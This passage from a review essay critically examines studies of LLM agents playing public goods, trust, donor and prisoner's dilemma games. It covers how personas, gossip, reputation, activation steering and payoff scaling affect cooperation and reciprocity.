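In the body of their paper, Cross and colleagues word the strategy question as "What's the best strategy for maximizing your long-term earnings in this game?" The longer prompt in their appendix also includes an instruction to be selfish. After the first round, it adds an instruction to consider adjusting strategy and the question "Should you be more or less cooperative as the rounds progress". Agents must then consider what the most successful players have done and whether they themselves could have earned more.

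Any of these sentences could lower contributions in the basic version. An agent told to be selfish has a reason to give nothing. The advice to learn from successful players can also reduce giving. Under the formula above, everyone in a group receives the same share of the pot, so whoever contributed least earned the most in that round. If all the agents copy the top earner, they copy the group's biggest free-rider, and contributions decline round by round even without the word "selfishly".

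The hint about changing over time probably isn't enough by itself to make agents contribute less. The theory-of-mind prompt for this game also asks how other players' strategies might change "as the rounds progress given the condition you are in", and agents with that prompt didn't reduce their contributions in the basic version. But the strategy prompt asks about the agent's own behaviour rather than other players', so the hint may still have had some effect.

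Selfishness is also compatible with high contributions under ostracism. Giving all 10 points instead of none lowers a player's payoff by 5 points in that round. If the player expects to earn 20 in the next round, giving everything is worthwhile as long as it reduces the chance of exclusion by more than 25 percentage points. A selfish agent that understands the rules might therefore give little in the basic version and a lot when others can exclude it. Selfishness is a harder explanation for the gossip version, where strategy agents gave about half their points although nobody could exclude them and future partners could respond only by giving less to the whole group.

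GPT-4o seems to have inferred that the three versions call for different behaviour, since the same instruction produced very different contributions in each. But the experiment can't show that an agent needs a separate component for strategic reflection. Researchers could compare the full prompt with one that leaves out "selfishly", one that leaves out the advice to copy successful players, and a persona that only says "You are selfish". Cross and colleagues also don't report results for an agent given the strategy question without the persona and theory-of-mind questions. If such an agent matched five effects, the other two components would be unnecessary here.

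Their check that the strategy agent still passes the trust experiment doesn't settle this, because the strategy question in that game doesn't mention selfishness or changing over time.

### Agents without a persona or theory of mind

Cross and colleagues write that agents without personas or theory of mind failed to reproduce key patterns, which they say confirms that both components are important. Their tables don't support this for the agent that lacks both. It gave 7.4 points more with gossip than in the basic version and 7.9 more with ostracism, and both differences are clearly significant. Its contributions also rose over the rounds under ostracism. The agent with both components matched the same three effects, but its averages were slightly further from the human ones.

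Adding only a persona made GPT-4o less sensitive to the rules. The increase from gossip fell from 7.4 points to 3.1, then returned to 8.2 when the agent also had the theory-of-mind questions. This is probably because a character description sets a level of generosity that the agent applies in every version of the game. In the trust experiment, agents with only a persona also sent about the same amount to punishers and non-punishers. The theory-of-mind wording made agents with personas respond more to the situation in both games, but in the public goods game it mostly restored a response that GPT-4o already had without a persona.

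Personas still brought the variation between individuals closer to the human level in the basic version, nearly doubling the standard deviation from 9.3 to 17.6, compared with 16.3 for humans. The scoring doesn't count this because variation between individuals isn't one of the six effects.

All these comparisons are also somewhat uncertain because agents in a session play with one another, so one unusually generous group can influence many others. The 120 agents in each design therefore provide less evidence than 120 independent players would. The same problem affects the human sessions. Cross and colleagues report contributions but not how often agents sent notes or excluded someone. These counts would help show whether the agents used gossip as people did, or gave more simply because the instructions mentioned it.

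### Discussion before each round

Cross and colleagues then used the strategy agent to predict the effect of adding an open discussion among the agents before each round of the version with gossip and ostracism. Average contributions rose significantly, from 35.76 to 38.17 points out of 60. The largest gain came in the first round, when agents otherwise had no way to coordinate.

The increase is only 0.4 points per round, and even with discussion the agents gave less than people had given without it. The result is therefore useful mainly for predicting the direction of the effect in human groups. That direction isn't surprising, since Cross and colleagues connect it to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that set their own rules. They didn't include a control discussion on an unrelated subject.

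### Gossip without individual personas

If GPT-4o responds to gossip without a persona, reputation alone may be enough to make agents cooperate. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with a system called ALIGN, in which agents publish comments on each other's behaviour. They gave every agent the same description, "self-interested, far-sighted, rational", so differences in personality can't explain the results.

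In each round of the main experiment, a donor may give up 1 unit so that a recipient gets 5. Nine agents play 36 rounds, and each possible pair meets exactly once, so a recipient can never repay its donor. Cooperation has to come from indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped others. After each round, the recipient chooses one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and writes a public message about the donor.

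Suppose that donors help anyone with a clean record and refuse everyone else. Each agent alternates between giving and receiving. If $c$ is the cost of a donation, $b$ is the benefit, and $\gamma$ is the weight on the next turn's payoff relative to the present one, an agent that keeps a clean record expects

$$-c + \gamma b - \gamma^2 c + \gamma^3 b - \dots = \frac{\gamma b - c}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

An agent that refuses to give gets nothing from then on. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if $\gamma \geq c/b$, where $c/b = 0.2$ in this game. However, this argument only works if the game has no known end. In a known last round, a donor has no reputation to protect and should refuse. Everyone can foresee this, so donors should also refuse in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

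The table gives the percentage of donors who cooperated. Zhu and colleagues told the agents in every column except the third that the game would continue indefinitely, although the program always stopped it after 36 rounds. In the last two columns, recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 instead of a message.

| | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known end | 0 or 1, agreed meaning | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning |
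|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 82 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 99 | 20 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 56 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 36 | 19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking | 0 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 81 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 47 | 26 |

Gossip increased cooperation in all eight models, but in most of them only when the game had no announced end. One sentence about the length of the game moved DeepSeek-V3.1 in its thinking mode from universal cooperation to none. This model also responded to the stated value of $\gamma$, cooperating in 100 per cent of rounds at 0.99, 80 per cent at 0.5 and none at 0.1, which is below the 0.2 threshold for cooperation to be worthwhile. GPT-4o mini almost always cooperated at all three values. The DeepSeek results complicate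 the claim that reasoning models are natural free-riders, because they show that some of these models cooperate fully when the rules make it worthwhile.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a binary signal can't substitute for written gossip. Their evidence for this is weak when the agents know what the digits mean. Four of the eight models cooperated less with the digits than with messages, and the other four cooperated at least as much. With five runs per model, the standard errors are large, and none of the four declines is more than about 1.2 standard errors. The drop for Qwen3-235B, from 69 to 36 per cent, could easily be due to chance.

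When the agents weren't told what the digits meant, cooperation collapsed in several models, most clearly in o4-mini. Its agents reasoned that a signal with no known meaning couldn't protect their reputation. The main advantage of written gossip may therefore be that every model already understands words like "generous" and "selfish" without an explanation. Zhu and colleagues accept that their results may depend partly on ideas about reputation and norms that the models learned in training. The comparison removes both the five tones and the free text, so it can't show whether the tones matter.

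GPT-4o mini cooperated just as much with an unexplained digit as with a written message. It may have interpreted 1 as approval. Or the announcement may have been enough, since donors read in the prompt that the recipient will publish something about them that every future agent can see. Cross and colleagues' gossip condition also doesn't show whether the announcement alone is enough. A version in which the program announces gossip but never delivers it would help answer this.

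Zhu and colleagues also removed agents' memory of their earlier reflections on how to reach their goal. Cooperation fell to zero in Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B but rose from 60 to 98 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A researcher who tested only one of these models might have concluded that reflection was essential to cooperation or that it was harmful, depending on the model.

The agents could exclude a player only by refusing to give. In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help others, and the other agents gave to it in at most 31 per cent of their encounters. But in a second game, where both players chose at once, as in a prisoner's dilemma, three of the chat models cooperated with the agent that always defected at least as often as with each other.

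### Costly punishment in the donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave agents an accurate record of past donations instead of gossip. In their donor game, 12 agents start with 10 units each. A donor gives up any amount, and the recipient receives double. Before deciding, the donor sees what share the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what share the recipient's partner in that exchange had given the turn before, and so on for up to three steps. This lets the donor distinguish a selfish refusal from a refusal to help someone selfish.

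After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and are prompted to modify this advice into a strategy of their own. The process runs for 10 generations. No agent has a persona, and every agent is prompted to finish with as many units as possible.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and GPT-4o became less cooperative. Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by average final resources, which exaggerates differences in generosity because donations compound. Agents would finish with about 394 units on average if every donor gave half its units each round, and about 5,400 if every donor gave 80 per cent.

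Cross and colleagues also used GPT-4o, and their strategy question, like Vallinder and Hughes's prompt, tells agents to learn from successful players. In the examples that Vallinder and Hughes print, where agents receive advice from top earners, a first-generation GPT-4o agent starts by giving 20 per cent and a tenth-generation agent 6 per cent, while the corresponding Claude agents start with 40 and 62 per cent. Cross and colleagues' strategy question might therefore not lower contributions in Claude as it did in GPT-4o.

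Claude's success also varied between runs. Cooperation grew in three of the five, where first-generation donors gave 50 to 54 per cent on average, but not in the other two, where they gave 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity for cooperation to grow. Five runs are too few to identify such a threshold, but they show that small initial differences can precede very different outcomes.

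In a second experiment, donors could also spend $x$ units to remove $2x$ from the recipient. Average resources increased for Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell substantially for Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and barely changed for GPT-4o agents. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65 per cent and Claude agents in only 0.06 per cent, or a handful of times across all five runs.

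Claude therefore can't have gained much from the punishments themselves. The threat may have been enough, as it was for people in the first round of Feinberg and colleagues' experiment. The prompt warns agents that "others may punish you too", and this sentence might have led Claude to write more generous strategies even if punishment was impossible. The gain could also be due to chance, since Claude's results varied so much without the option to punish. Researchers could separate the threat from actual punishment by keeping the sentence in the prompt but having the program ignore every attempt to punish. With Claude, almost every encounter would proceed as before, so any remaining gain would have to come from the wording or from chance.

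## Backstories, traits and motives in trust and prisoner's dilemma games

A persona can change how often an agent cooperates, how it responds to its partner's last move, or both. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability $q_C$ after its partner cooperates and $q_D$ after its partner defects. The difference $q_C - q_D$ measures reciprocity. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for an agent that always cooperates or always defects.

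For example, suppose an agent has $q_C = 0.9$ and $q_D = 0.1$, and a kinder persona raises only $q_D$, to 0.5. Against a partner that cooperates at random half the time, the agent's cooperation rate rises from 50 to about 70 per cent, but its reciprocity, $q_C - q_D$, falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Someone who looked only at the average cooperation rate would conclude that the persona had worked well and miss the loss of reciprocity.

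Both probabilities can be estimated by pairing an agent with partners that follow fixed rules. Excluding the first round, the agent's cooperation rate estimates $q_C$ against a partner that always cooperates and $q_D$ against one that always defects. These estimates are rough because an agent that has met five defections in a row may be responding to all five rather than only the last.

### Backstories in the trust game

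The sender in a single-round trust game has no earlier move to respond to, so a persona can only change how much the sender gives. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. Agents with these personas each received $10, wrote down their beliefs, desires and intentions, and then chose an amount to send. The models included GPT-4, several versions of GPT-3.5, and the open models Llama 2 and Vicuna.

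In the trust game, GPT-4 agents sent 6.90 dollars on average, compared with about 6 dollars for people. To find out how much of this was trust, Xie and colleagues also ran a dictator game, in which the other player still receives three times the amount sent but can't return anything. GPT-4 agents sent 6.30 dollars in that game, while people sent only 3.60. The chance of getting money back therefore added 2.40 dollars to what people sent and a quarter as much, 0.60 dollars, to what GPT-4 sent. The effect has the same direction in both, and Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as humans do, but most of what looks like trust in GPT-4 is generosity.

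Describing the partner had an effect of similar size. Compared with the original game, GPT-4 agents sent $0.55 more when the prompt described the receiver as a woman and $0.21 less when it described a man. This $0.76 gap is larger than the effect of letting the receiver return money. Most models also sent more to humans than to other AI agents. Compared with the original game, Vicuna-33b, for instance, sent $0.40 more to a human and $0.84 less to an AI agent.

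Only a few models, including GPT-4, responded in the intended direction to both of the direct instructions, "you need to trust the other player" and "you must not trust the other ...". Most models sent less when told not to trust. A sender who fully obeyed would presumably send nothing, but the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 cut its average by only 1.26 dollars. Xie and colleagues infer that trust is easier to undermine than to enhance. For GPT-4, this could be partly because it already sent 6.90 dollars out of 10, which left more room to go down than up.

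Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's average by only 0.02 dollars, perhaps because the agents already wrote out their beliefs and intentions before deciding.

All the agents in these comparisons had a persona, so the results don't show the effect of giving an agent a backstory. Comparing repeated runs of one persona with runs of different personas would show how much of the variation in amounts comes from the personas and how much from random sampling.

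Xie and colleagues also ran a repeated version with 16 pairs of agents per model. The share that the receiver returned stayed roughly stable from round to round, as it generally does among people, in 14 of the GPT-4 pairs but only 9 of the GPT-3.5 pairs. A stable share means that the receiver returns more money when the sender sends more, which is a form of reciprocity. But a receiver that always returns half would also produce a stable share, and a stable share doesn't show whether senders adjust to what they got back.

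### Stated beliefs and the money sent

A backstory can affect behaviour only if the model draws conclusions from it. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's statements about a type of person match how it then role-plays such a person. They used two sizes of Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2 27B, with 50 personas that combined demographic details with randomly assigned personality traits.

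The model first ranks the possible values of an attribute, such as age groups, by how much trust it expects from each. It then plays the sender once for every persona. Finally, the experimenters rank the same groups by the average amount they sent and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

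The median correlation across nine attributes ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the wording of the question. Openness gave a perfect match in every case. The results for age were much less stable. Llama 3.1 70B's ranking was the exact reverse of its behaviour when it was asked about trust in general, but matched its behaviour exactly when it was asked about dollars sent in the game.

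Some of these correlations mean little. US citizenship presumably has only two values, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1. If an attribute hardly affects the amount sent, the order of its groups is mostly chance, so a poor match with the stated ranking isn't evidence of inconsistency. The predicted effect sizes are more informative. When asked in dollars, all three models overestimated the share of variation that openness explains by about 55 percentage points.

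Mannekote and colleagues then put beliefs into the prompt before the agent chose an amount. Some agents received the model's own ranking, and others received an altered one. The table shows the correlation between the ranking in the prompt and the agents' behaviour. The prompt contained no ranking in the first row, so that row uses the ranking the model had given earlier.

| Beliefs in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
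|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

This resembles the component method of Cross and colleagues. In the two Llama models, the model's own answer made its behaviour consistent with that answer, but in Gemma the match between answer and behaviour disappeared. An altered belief had little influence on any of the models, so a researcher who wants to simulate a population in which, say, older people are more trusting can't rely on stating that in the prompt.

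In a longer version of up to six rounds, the agents also forecast what they would send, and their errors mostly grew with the length of the forecast. The receivers returned a fixed 1, 3 or 5 dollars, or everything they had if it was less. A sender who passes 1 dollar to the 3-dollar receiver gets 3 back and gains nothing by sending more. Because the receivers didn't reward greater trust, this version can't show whether the agents would have reciprocated.

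### Motives against fixed partners

In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) gave agents a motive instead of a life story. They wrote three short descriptions for each of four motives, such as "a selfless philanthropist" for an altruistic agent and "a ruthless equities trader" for a competitive one. Control prompts described the agent as a participant in a psychology experiment or a helpful assistant, or gave no description.

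Three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 played a six-round prisoner's dilemma disguised as a choice between two investment projects. Each player earned 5 dollars if both cooperated and 3 dollars if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 dollars and the cooperator earned nothing. Phelps and Russell varied details that shouldn't matter, including the names and order of the options, capitalization and the partner's pronoun. These variations produced 450 simulated participants and make it unlikely that the results depend on one wording.

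Each participant played against four programmed partners. One always cooperated, one always defected, and two played tit-for-tat, one starting with cooperation and the other with defection. The table shows average cooperation across all partners and versions. The last three columns measure reciprocity as the odds of cooperating with the partner that always cooperated, divided by the odds of cooperating with the one that always defected. Odds are the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting. The values are calculated from Phelps and Russell's reported odds ratios, and a value of 1 means that the agent treated both partners alike.

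| Motive | Average cooperation | March version | June version | November version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 2.2 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Cooperative | 62% | 4.1 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Control | 56% | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Selfish | 41% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Competitive | 34% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The motives changed both the level of cooperation and the response to the partner. In all three versions, agents with a cooperative motive distinguished between the cooperator and the defector more than the control group did, and agents with a selfish or competitive motive did so less. An odds ratio of 6.3 would correspond, for example, to cooperating 40 per cent of the time with the defector and 81 per cent with the cooperator.

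The behaviour of altruistic agents depended most on the model version. With the November model, they cooperated at least 75 per cent of the time with every partner, which is consistent with altruism but leaves them open to exploitation. Altruistic agents on the June model sharply reduced their cooperation when their partner defected.

Even the cooperative agents were far from playing tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player that starts by cooperating would cooperate in one of six rounds with a constant defector, and in three with a tit-for-tat partner that starts by defecting, because the two would take turns cooperating. Phelps and Russell found no significant difference in the agents' cooperation between these two partners in any version.

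Two opposite behaviors could explain this. Some agents may have kept cooperating despite the first defection. Others may have stopped cooperating after it and never discovered that their partner would have responded to cooperation. Either behavior would produce similar totals against the two partners, so only an analysis of individual rounds could distinguish them.

A selfish agent can also earn more by cooperating in some rounds than by always defecting, depending on its partner's strategy. Against tit-for-tat that starts with cooperation, constant defection earns $7 + 5 \times 3 = 22$ dollars, while cooperating for five rounds and defecting in the last earns $5 \times 5 + 7 = 32$. Against a partner that always cooperates, constant defection earns the most, 42 dollars. A selfish agent that has worked out its partner's strategy should therefore cooperate more with tit-for-tat than with an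 unconditional cooperator. In the June version, the selfish agents' odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times as high with tit-for-tat, but the other two versions showed no significant difference.

All agents were prompted to earn as much money as possible and to stay consistent with their role. These instructions could conflict, which may have made the altruists less generous. The selfish and competitive descriptions also overlap, because the competitive trader "prioritizes personal gain".

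Phelps and Russell also ran a one-round dictator game. Agents with an altruistic motive gave away 44 per cent of the money, compared with 38 per cent for cooperative agents, 18 per cent for the control group, 5 per cent for selfish agents and 3 per cent for competitive ones. The relative differences are much larger than in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because a dictator cannot respond to a partner's behaviour and can rely only on the description.

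### Agreeableness in three GPT models

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) used these traits as personas for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5.

Each model first took a standard 44-item personality questionnaire 20 times. All three models scored about 4.3 out of 5 on agreeableness, compared with 3.7 for people, and about 2 on neuroticism, compared with 3.0. The models then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, 100 against each of five programmed opponents. One opponent always cooperated, one always defected, one played at random, one played tit-for-tat, and one played "grim trigger", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects from then on.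 Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player 0.

Adding the model's own five scores to the prompt increased cooperation in all three models, but against different opponents. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o cooperated significantly more with the constant defector and the random player, and earned less as a result. With the other three opponents, GPT-3.5's cooperation barely changed and GPT-4o's didn't rise significantly. The persona raised $q_D$ and left $q_C$ about the same, so both models became more cooperative and less reciprocal.

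GPT-5 changed differently. Without a personality, and with the ten-round length stated in the prompt, it often cooperated until the last round and then defected. Against tit-for-tat, this earns $9 \times 3 + 5 = 32$ points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. With its personality scores in the prompt, GPT-5 cooperated almost all the time with the three cooperative opponents, only slightly more than before with the constant defector, and modestly more with the random player. The persona therefore mostly removed last-round defections, which lowered GPT-5's score against tit-for-tat by about 2 points.

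Sakai and colleagues conclude that newer models can become more cooperative without becoming much easier to exploit. This is plausible, but they tested differences only within each model, and they ran GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum. Three models from one company also aren't enough to establish a trend.

Sakai and colleagues set each trait score to 1 or 5 while keeping the others unchanged. Agreeableness had by far the strongest effect. When it was 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. When it was 5, GPT-4o cooperated even more with the constant defector and the random player than it did at its original score, while the newer GPT-5 still cooperated less than the two older models.

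An agent that never cooperates shows no reciprocity, and it also does badly by selfish standards. Against tit-for-tat it earns $5 + 9 \times 1 = 14$ points, less than half of what it would get by cooperating. Sakai and colleagues argue that personality can't work through simple compliance with the prompt, because the models adjusted to their opponents. This holds for high agreeableness, but at a score of 1 the models always defected, as they would if they were simply complying. They also write that the models never clearly exploited others, although an agent that always defects against an unconditional cooperator takes all 50 available points and leaves its partner with none.

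Psychologists define agreeableness partly as cooperativeness, so assigning an agent a low score is close to instructing it to defect. Most effects of the other traits were small, and some reversed between models. For example, low conscientiousness made GPT-3.5 cooperate less with the opponent that always defected, but GPT-4o cooperate more.

It's also unclear why models cooperated more when the prompt only listed their own personality scores. The likely reason is that their agreeableness score, 4.3, is high. If so, a prompt with the human average of 3.7 should have a weaker effect. If any list of personality scores had the same effect, the cause would have to be something else, such as the suggestion that the agent is a person.

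### Steering a trait inside the model

A trait in the prompt is a piece of text that the model can interpret. Researchers can also induce a trait by changing the numbers that the model computes internally, called activations. In outline, they give the model pairs of prompts that express opposite ends of a trait and record the activations for each. The typical difference between the two gives a direction $v$. During the game, the program replaces an activation $h$ with

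$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and the sign determines whether the model expresses more or less of the trait. The game prompt doesn't have to mention personality at all.

Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, steered the Big Five traits in Mistral-Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The agent played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with prison sentences as payoffs. Each player served one year if both cooperated and three if both defected. If only one defected, that player went free and the other served five years.

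Ong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on reciprocity because they measured responses to the partner separately. The table gives medians for the unsteered model and for the same model steered towards agreeableness.

| | Unsteered | More agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a partner that always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Cooperates after a random partner returns to cooperation | 0.00 | 0.75 |
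| Defects in response to a random partner's defection | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The unsteered model punished every defection ($q_D = 0$). The agreeable model almost never defected against a partner that always cooperated, so its $q_C$ was close to 1. It also often cooperated after a defection, with a $q_D$ of about 0.75 against a random partner and 0.44 against a constant defector. The difference suggests that it still responded to its partner's record, not just the last move.

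An agent that cooperates with a constant defector serves two extra years each time, so one that does so in 44 per cent of ten rounds serves about 39 years instead of 30. When two agreeable agents played each other, however, they served 60 per cent fewer years in total than two unsteered agents. Agents steered towards agreeableness or conscientiousness were good for the pair as a whole, but they did worst individually when their partner had a different trait.

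Steering also affected honesty. In a version where players announced "cooperate" or "defect" before each round, the unsteered model broke its announcement 70 per cent of the time. Increasing agreeableness reduced this to 0 per cent against an altruistic partner and 10 per cent against a selfish one, while increasing conscientiousness reduced it to 10 and 20 per cent respectively. An agent that honestly announces cooperation to a selfish partner makes itself easier to exploit.

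Ong et al. and Sakai et al. found the same trade-off with different methods, which makes it less likely that the effect comes only from the word "agreeableness" in the prompt. This agreement doesn't show that the steered model has anything like a personality, because the direction $v$ comes from prompts about the trait and may carry the same association with cooperation.

The two experiments also can't show whether steering makes agents more exploitable than prompting does, because the models, payoffs and strength of the manipulation all differed. GPT-5 with a prompted personality remained cautious towards defectors, while the steered Mistral-Nemo did not. Handa, Wu and colleagues, in *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*, compare prompting, additional training and activation steering within one evaluation framework. With such a framework, researchers could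 match the methods on how agreeable the model sounds, then compare how often it gives in to a defector under each method in a repeated game with fixed opponents.

### How much depends on the model

If a persona had a reliable meaning, different models would play it roughly the same way. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave the same 20 backstories to four small open models: Ministral 3B, Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B and a small version of Gemma 4. Split or Steal is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players talk before they choose. Players get 3 points each if both split and 1 each if both steal, and a player who steals from one who splits gets 5.

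Each model played every persona for 15 rounds at each of two temperature settings, for a total of 160 sessions and 2,400 rounds. The partner was always GPT-4.1 mini, which was told how to talk but not how to play. All conversations were in European Portuguese because the researchers plan to repeat the game with people in Portugal.

The characters included Pedro, a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit, and João, who is unemployed and in debt. Both players split in about 74 per cent of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11 per cent. Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, at both temperatures, so most backstories evidently made little difference to their decisions. The two Gemma models varied more, with some sessions resembling tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

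Since all four models played the same characters, the personas can't explain the differences between models. Differences between personas are harder to assess. Leon and colleagues sorted the characters into five groups and found that trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most, while the "analytical" group exploited the partner most often. That group had only two characters, a detached rationalist and a gambler, so the result could easily reflect something specific to one of them. The experiment also didn't test the models without personas, so it doesn't show how cooperative each model is by default.

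The conversations also complicate the comparison between models. Ministral often ended its messages by stating its decision, so its partner could know the move in advance. Some of Ministral's success at mutual cooperation may therefore come from announcing its intentions.

The experiment provides little evidence about reciprocity because agents' partners rarely defected. An agent that always splits and one that plays tit-for-tat behave identically as long as their partners keep splitting. The rarest outcome was an agent splitting while its partner stole.

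This is unfortunate because some characters' backstories describe how they respond to others, not just a general disposition. Hugo "retaliates if betrayed", while Beatriz "forgives easily". If a model acted on these descriptions against a partner that defects at random, like the one Sakai and colleagues used, both characters should cooperate after the partner cooperates, but only Beatriz should cooperate after it defects. If the backstories only made each character cooperate more or less often, whatever the partner did, the model would be using them to set a level of kindness and ignoring the parts about reciprocity.

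## When a cooperative persona lowers cooperation

Personas that describe an agent as kind or selfish usually move cooperation in the expected direction, as Phelps and Russell found. But in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) told each agent either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish.", and in many conditions the agents told they were selfish cooperated more. The result depended on the model and on the size of the numbers in the payoff matrix, which shouldn't matter under standard game theory.

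### The same game in smaller units

The agents played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, which the prompt presented as a criminal interrogation. In every round, each agent chose Option A or Option B and received a penalty. The prompt told them to keep their total penalty as low as possible. The table gives the penalties, with the row player's first.

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
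|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Option B** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Lower numbers are better here, so Option A is defection. It gives a player 6 instead of 10 if the other chooses A, and 0 instead of 2 if the other chooses B. Option B is cooperation, because two players get 2 each if they both choose it and 6 each if they both choose A.

Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by one of ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. Multiplying by 0.1, for example, turns 10, 6, 2 and 0 into 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Let $\lambda$ be the multiplier, and suppose that a player expects the other to choose B with probability $q$. In a single round, choosing B instead of A then adds an expected penalty of

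$$\lambda[2q + 10(1-q)] - \lambda[6(1-q)] = \lambda(4-2q).$$

This is positive for every $q$ and $\lambda$, so A is always better in a single round. Over ten rounds, the multiplier scales every strategy's total penalty by the same factor, so it can't change which strategy is best. Standard theory therefore predicts the same behaviour at all ten scales.

As Han and colleagues point out, this assumes that the agent cares only about the penalties. Suppose the agent also gets a fixed benefit $k$ from cooperating, perhaps because its persona calls it cooperative. In a single round, it cooperates if $k > \lambda(4-2q)$, so small stakes make cooperation more likely. A cooperative persona could then have a larger effect at small stakes, but it should still raise cooperation.

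The five main models were Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Each played against itself in five languages, with all four pairings of the two persona lines and ten repetitions, for 10,000 games in total. Agents didn't know each other's persona.

### The persona effect at each scale

The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices under the cooperative line minus the percentage under the selfish line. A negative number means the selfish line produced more cooperation. The last column is for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Han and colleagues report separately because its provider had labelled it a preview.

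| Multiplier | Claude | GPT | Gemini 3.5 | Qwen | Grok | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −21.1 | −17.2 | −33.5 | −90.1 | −45.4 | +55.2 |
| 0.1 | −23.2 | −9.8 | −57.8 | −92.2 | −42.8 | +60.2 |
| 0.25 | +20.6 | +1.5 | +12.2 | −81.1 | −26.3 | +64.0 |
| 0.5 | +20.0 | −2.6 | +23.4 | −76.8 | −48.4 | +67.0 |
| 1 | +17.9 | −5.3 | +24.1 | −70.2 | −32.3 | +69.3 |
| 2 | +26.1 | +3.2 | +25.8 | −63.5 | −16.7 | +68.1 |
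| 5 | +27.7 | +4.1 | +31.3 | −69.0 | −23.5 | +70.7 |
| 10 | +15.8 | +5.5 | +20.3 | −60.2 | −20.6 | +69.6 |
| 100 | +16.8 | −1.7 | +19.3 | −65.7 | −51.5 | +65.9 |
| 1,000 | +21.1 | +10.0 | +23.0 | −56.6 | −23.4 | +69.2 |

At the two smallest scales, where no penalty is above 1, all five main models cooperated more under the selfish line. At scales of 0.25 and above, Claude and Gemini 3.5 cooperated less under it, as expected, and the average effect on GPT was close to zero. Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish line at every scale, while a sixth model, Gemini 3.1, never did.

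Average cooperation can hide a reversal like this. Gemini 3.5's average rose only from 69 per cent at a multiplier of 0.1 to 77 per cent at 1. Half the agents had the cooperative line and half had the selfish line, so these averages and the gaps in the table imply that cooperation rose from about 41 to 89 per cent under the cooperative line and fell from about 98 to 65 per cent under the selfish line.

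The effect was strongest in Qwen, which across all scales cooperated 7 per cent of the time under the cooperative line and 80 per cent under the selfish one. In about 60 per cent of cases, a Qwen agent made the same choice in all ten rounds, so the persona often led an agent to act against it for the whole game.

Every agent in the experiment had a persona, so the results can't show whether the cooperative line lowered cooperation, the selfish line raised it, or both.

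Han and colleagues also compared how much an agent's choice depended on its partner's last move and on its own. Reciprocity is again $q_C - q_D$, the difference that the partner's last move makes, but averaged over the agent's own last move. Persistence is the difference that the agent's own last move makes:

$$\text{persistence} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_{CC}+p_{CD})-(p_{DC}+p_{DD})\big].$$

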